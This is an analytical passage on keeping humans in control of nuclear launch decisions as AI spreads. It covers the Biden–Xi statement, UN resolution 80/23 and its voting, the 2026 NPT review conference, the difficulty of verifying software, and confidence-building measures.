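When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is weaker than a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions, because a president who relies entirely on a program's advice can still claim to have made the decision. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) nevertheless describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of those decisions.

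The table compares this wording with the 2022 promise and with a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control, which no nuclear-armed state has accepted. The classifications are interpretations of the wording, and governments could dispute several of them.

| What the state does | Biden and Xi: human control over the decision | 2022: human control over critical steps in informing and executing | A complete ban on AI |
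|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts warning data and officers check the results | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The leader sees only a program's verdict and approves the strike it recommends | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| The leader orders a strike, and AI chooses the targets and transmits the order with no one involved | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The leader switches on software that may launch missiles days later | Open to dispute | Forbidden | Forbidden if the software counts as AI |

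The bottom row covers the autonomous nuclear response system. Under Biden and Xi's wording, a state with such a system could argue that its leader decided to use nuclear weapons by switching it on. That argument is weaker under the 2022 wording, because nobody would be involved when the system assessed the attack and sent the order.

A complete ban looks safest in the table, but it would also forbid useful software. For example, it would stop work on using AI to protect American nuclear command networks from cyberattack, which Scharre and Depp (2026) mention in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

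### India, Russia, Israel and North Korea

SIPRI reported in June 2025 that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control. That count fits the five named so far: Britain, China, France, Pakistan and the United States. India made a similar statement on 3 November, when its delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

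India repeated the principle on 19 October 2026, when Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told the same committee that the decision "should be taken by humans". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) describes this as support for a human in the loop. But Tewari's quoted words are closer to the Biden–Xi wording and don't cover the advice a leader receives or what happens after the decision.

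Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but it does not clearly rule out the president delegating the launch to a machine in advance, as Soviet officials once considered doing with Perimeter. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them in a particular way without admitting that they exist. North Korea's 2022 law requires automatic retaliation in some circumstances but does not specify whether people or machines would carry it out.

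A state's failure to promise human control over its nuclear weapons is weak evidence that it has automated anything. Israel has another reason to avoid such a promise, since it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and a Russian or North Korean leader who wants personal control may see no need to reassure foreigners about it. But without a promise, other governments have no public standard to hold these states to.

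### The General Assembly vote of 2025

Mexico tried to get all the nuclear-armed states to accept one standard. Its proposal became the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demands that people keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures (steps that make states less suspicious of each other's intentions).

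The resolution does not ban AI, but its demand for human control applies to all nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI. That includes a dead hand that runs on a fixed rule. The sentence about autonomous decisions covers only systems that use AI.

According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were six nuclear-armed states (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. India abstained when the proposal was in committee. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

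Three of the states voting against had promised human control, so they are unlikely to have objected to the basic principle. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) links the American vote to the Trump administration's hostility to international controls on AI. However, the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" to explain its vote against a separate, broader resolution on military AI, not the nuclear one. Britain and France did not vote against the broader resolution, so hostility to all UN work on military AI cannot explain their votes on the nuclear one.

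France explained the nuclear votes on behalf of all three allies. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) begins by supporting the eventual goal of a world without nuclear weapons and calls the NPT the foundation for reaching it. The allies probably opposed the resolution partly because it goes further than their own promise. They had promised human control over critical actions, whereas the Assembly demanded it over entire command systems and wanted them to publish how they would maintain it.

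Other governments were more open about their reservations. India said that states lacked a common understanding of some of the resolution's concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the resolution took too little account of what human control means for nuclear weapons. It also objected that one paragraph confused the weaknesses of AI with those of digital systems in general. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the resolution much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear powers that rejected it anyway.

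The Swiss and Indian point about definitions is serious, because two governments could sign the same text and believe they had promised different things about different equipment. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that some countries may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop and others a human on the loop. China and the United States may also mean different things by nuclear command, control and communications. In China, the term mainly refers to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces.

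### What happened in 2026

The NPT's members had another chance to agree on AI in nuclear command at their review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Several complained that the first draft of the final document did too little about it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. The last draft did not mention it. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts and had insisted on hedging it until it meant nothing.

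Rauf's account suggests that Britain, France and the United States could accept some wording on AI in an NPT document, despite their votes in the General Assembly. His account is also the only support for the claim about Russia. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, name two other paragraphs, on North Korea and on a nuclear power plant in occupied Ukraine, that negotiators dropped in the final round, apparently because of Russian objections. The conference then failed to adopt any final document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran, so a paragraph on AI would not have been adopted either.

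In June 2026 Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability. They see "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states that people must control nuclear use. They call China's statement with the United States a valuable first step, one they had argued for in 2024, but think much work remains. They also report that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense, which is concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The department has used AI to support planning and intelligence analysis for operations in Iran.

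The low priority of nuclear AI is mostly good news for arms control, because states give up weapons more easily before they have paid for them and built plans around them. It is less reassuring about conventional war, where faster planning could lead to a nuclear crisis. Another false alarm, or a report that a rival has automated its retaliation, might also quickly raise the priority of nuclear AI.

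In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which officials could use to work out what each side meant by "the decision to use nuclear weapons." But the two governments disagreed sharply in public that month. The Russian technology outlet CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) that, at a Security Council meeting, the American representative firmly opposed global management of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation. Such a disagreement need not stop the two governments from discussing nuclear accidents, since the United States and the Soviet Union did so while disagreeing about far more.

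CNews also reports that in November a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution covers access to AI and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it, and explicitly excludes military uses. Russia is therefore willing to write UN rules for AI, but this resolution leaves out military rules that might affect its own forces.

By early December, 75 states had called for full human control of nuclear weapons at the first review conference of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The call adds to the political pressure on those nine, but the states that made it have no nuclear weapons.

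### Why inspectors could not simply look

Older nuclear agreements limited large objects, such as missiles and bombers that inspectors could count and silos that satellites could photograph during construction. Rauf notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, leaving no agreed ceilings, inspections or exchanges of data. A treaty on software would require states to give each other more access than they now do for missiles.

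Software is also much easier to hide. A program that could launch missiles might sit on one computer among thousands. Suppose one of 250 components in a command network contained a forbidden trigger and inspectors examined 25 at random. They would have a 10 per cent chance of examining the one with the trigger. Seven inspections, each with a new random selection, would raise the chance to about 52 per cent, but only if the inspectors recognised the trigger and nobody had moved it before they arrived.

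The owner could also change the program after the inspection. To detect this, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the program's code that changes if the code does. A matching fingerprint on a later visit would show that the computer still held the approved program. Inspectors could not use it to check for a second computer in another bunker, or to tell whether someone had switched a program like Lowther and McGiffin's to automatic mode.

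Military secrecy is the hardest of these obstacles to remove. To show that a system could not launch by itself, a state might have to reveal which sensors it relies on, how its bunkers communicate and what happens if its leaders die. An enemy could use that information to block retaliation, so the most convincing proof of human control could weaken the second-strike capability that made the state feel safe enough to offer that proof.

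If the system used machine learning, even complete access might not show inspectors what it would do, because engineers cannot reliably predict a large neural network's behaviour from its code. Inspectors who knew exactly what the software did would still have to find out how people used it. On paper, a president who always approved the program's recommendation within seconds would look the same as one who considered each recommendation carefully.

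### Measures that do not require the code

Most practical proposals avoid inspecting software. Messmer suggests extending the Biden–Xi statement to all nuclear-armed states or, if they cannot agree on a joint text, having each make its own declaration. Separate declarations would be quick, and Russia could make one without appearing to follow the United States. But each government would choose its own wording, which could add to the existing differences.

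Shared definitions would reduce those differences. Su, Wan and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising and work out how human oversight applies to each nuclear function. Negotiators could start with questions that governments can answer without identifying any of their sensors. Does activating a system that may fire later count as a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons? Must a person assess the warning data? Can an officer cancel the launch?

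States could also exchange information about how their systems have failed or might fail. The United States could have told the Soviet Union in 1980 that a routine test message should never have the same format as an attack warning. That lesson would have helped Soviet engineers avoid a false alarm without helping them attack American computers. Engineers today could warn each other that a language model changed its advice when someone reworded the prompt. States would probably keep quiet about faults they had not yet repaired, since an enemy could exploit them, so the exchange would work best for old failures and general lessons.

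When a state writes a promise into domestic law, legislators and auditors with security clearances can check it by reading contracts and questioning officers in ways that no foreign inspector could. This is of little use where parliament does not supervise the armed forces, and a rival government may doubt that the auditors are independent. But even if other governments do not trust the law, it can still stop a project that the state would otherwise have started.

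Outsiders can best check measures that concern equipment and launch postures. If a state stores its warheads several kilometres from its missiles, no program can fire a nuclear weapon until people have brought the two together. Satellites might detect the vehicles moving, and inspectors could visit the storage sites without examining any computers. Since 1998, India has put forward a UN resolution calling on nuclear powers to lower the alert status of their weapons. Lower alert would leave more time to stop the consequences of dangerous software, though it would not prevent a government from writing it.

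States could also limit sensors. Two rivals might agree to keep uncrewed vessels that track submarines out of certain waters, so that each would worry less about losing its ability to retaliate. A navy can detect some violations, though quiet vessels might escape notice. The states with the most vulnerable forces would find all these limits hardest to accept. A government that expects a disarming attack does not want its warheads in storage. A rival with better submarines also has little reason to stop searching for the other side's.

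### Whether an uncheckable promise is worth anything

A sceptic can argue that the promises are worthless, because a state that intends to keep people in control will do so without promising, and a state that wants an automatic system can promise not to build one and then do so. On this view, a declaration may also do harm by reassuring honest governments while a dishonest one gains an advantage.

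The usual reply is that a promise raises the cost of breaking it. Let *G* be what a government thinks it would gain by secretly automating its forces, *p* the chance that others find out, and *K* the cost of exposure, such as lost allies or a rival's military response. Automating looks worthwhile when

*G* > *pK*.

Suppose the gain from automating (*G*) is 10, the chance of exposure (*p*) is 20 per cent and the loss if exposed (*K*) is 30. The expected loss is 6, which is less than the gain, so the government automates. If a public promise doubles the loss from exposure to 60, the expected loss rises to 12 and the government doesn't automate. But if the chance of exposure is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is 3 even with the promise, and the government automates.

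The reply therefore depends on *p*, which nobody knows. It is above zero because engineers leave, officers give interviews and purchasing records leak, as the Danwatch investigation into Russia's bunker showed. But even with those records and decades of testimony, some doubt remains about how Perimeter is triggered. Exposure is more likely in a country with a free press than in a closed one, so the same promise may restrain the United States more than North Korea.

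But an automatic system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. A government that wanted to frighten its rivals with one would have to announce it, or at least hint at it, and would thereby break its promise in public. The sceptic's worry applies better to a government that only wants to be sure of retaliating even if it is destroyed, and does not care whether anyone knows beforehand.

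The fear that a cheat will gain an advantage is also weaker here than in most arms control. A state that secretly keeps 100 extra missiles may put its rival at a disadvantage, but a state that secretly connects its missiles to a faulty computer endangers itself as well, and its rival would not become safer by copying it. A state with secure submarines can keep its promise even if its rivals break theirs. But a state that could lose its arsenal in half an hour might lose the ability to retaliate if it kept the promise. A declaration would probably restrain such a state only if something else first made it less afraid, such as lower alert levels on both sides or limits on the weapons that threaten its forces.
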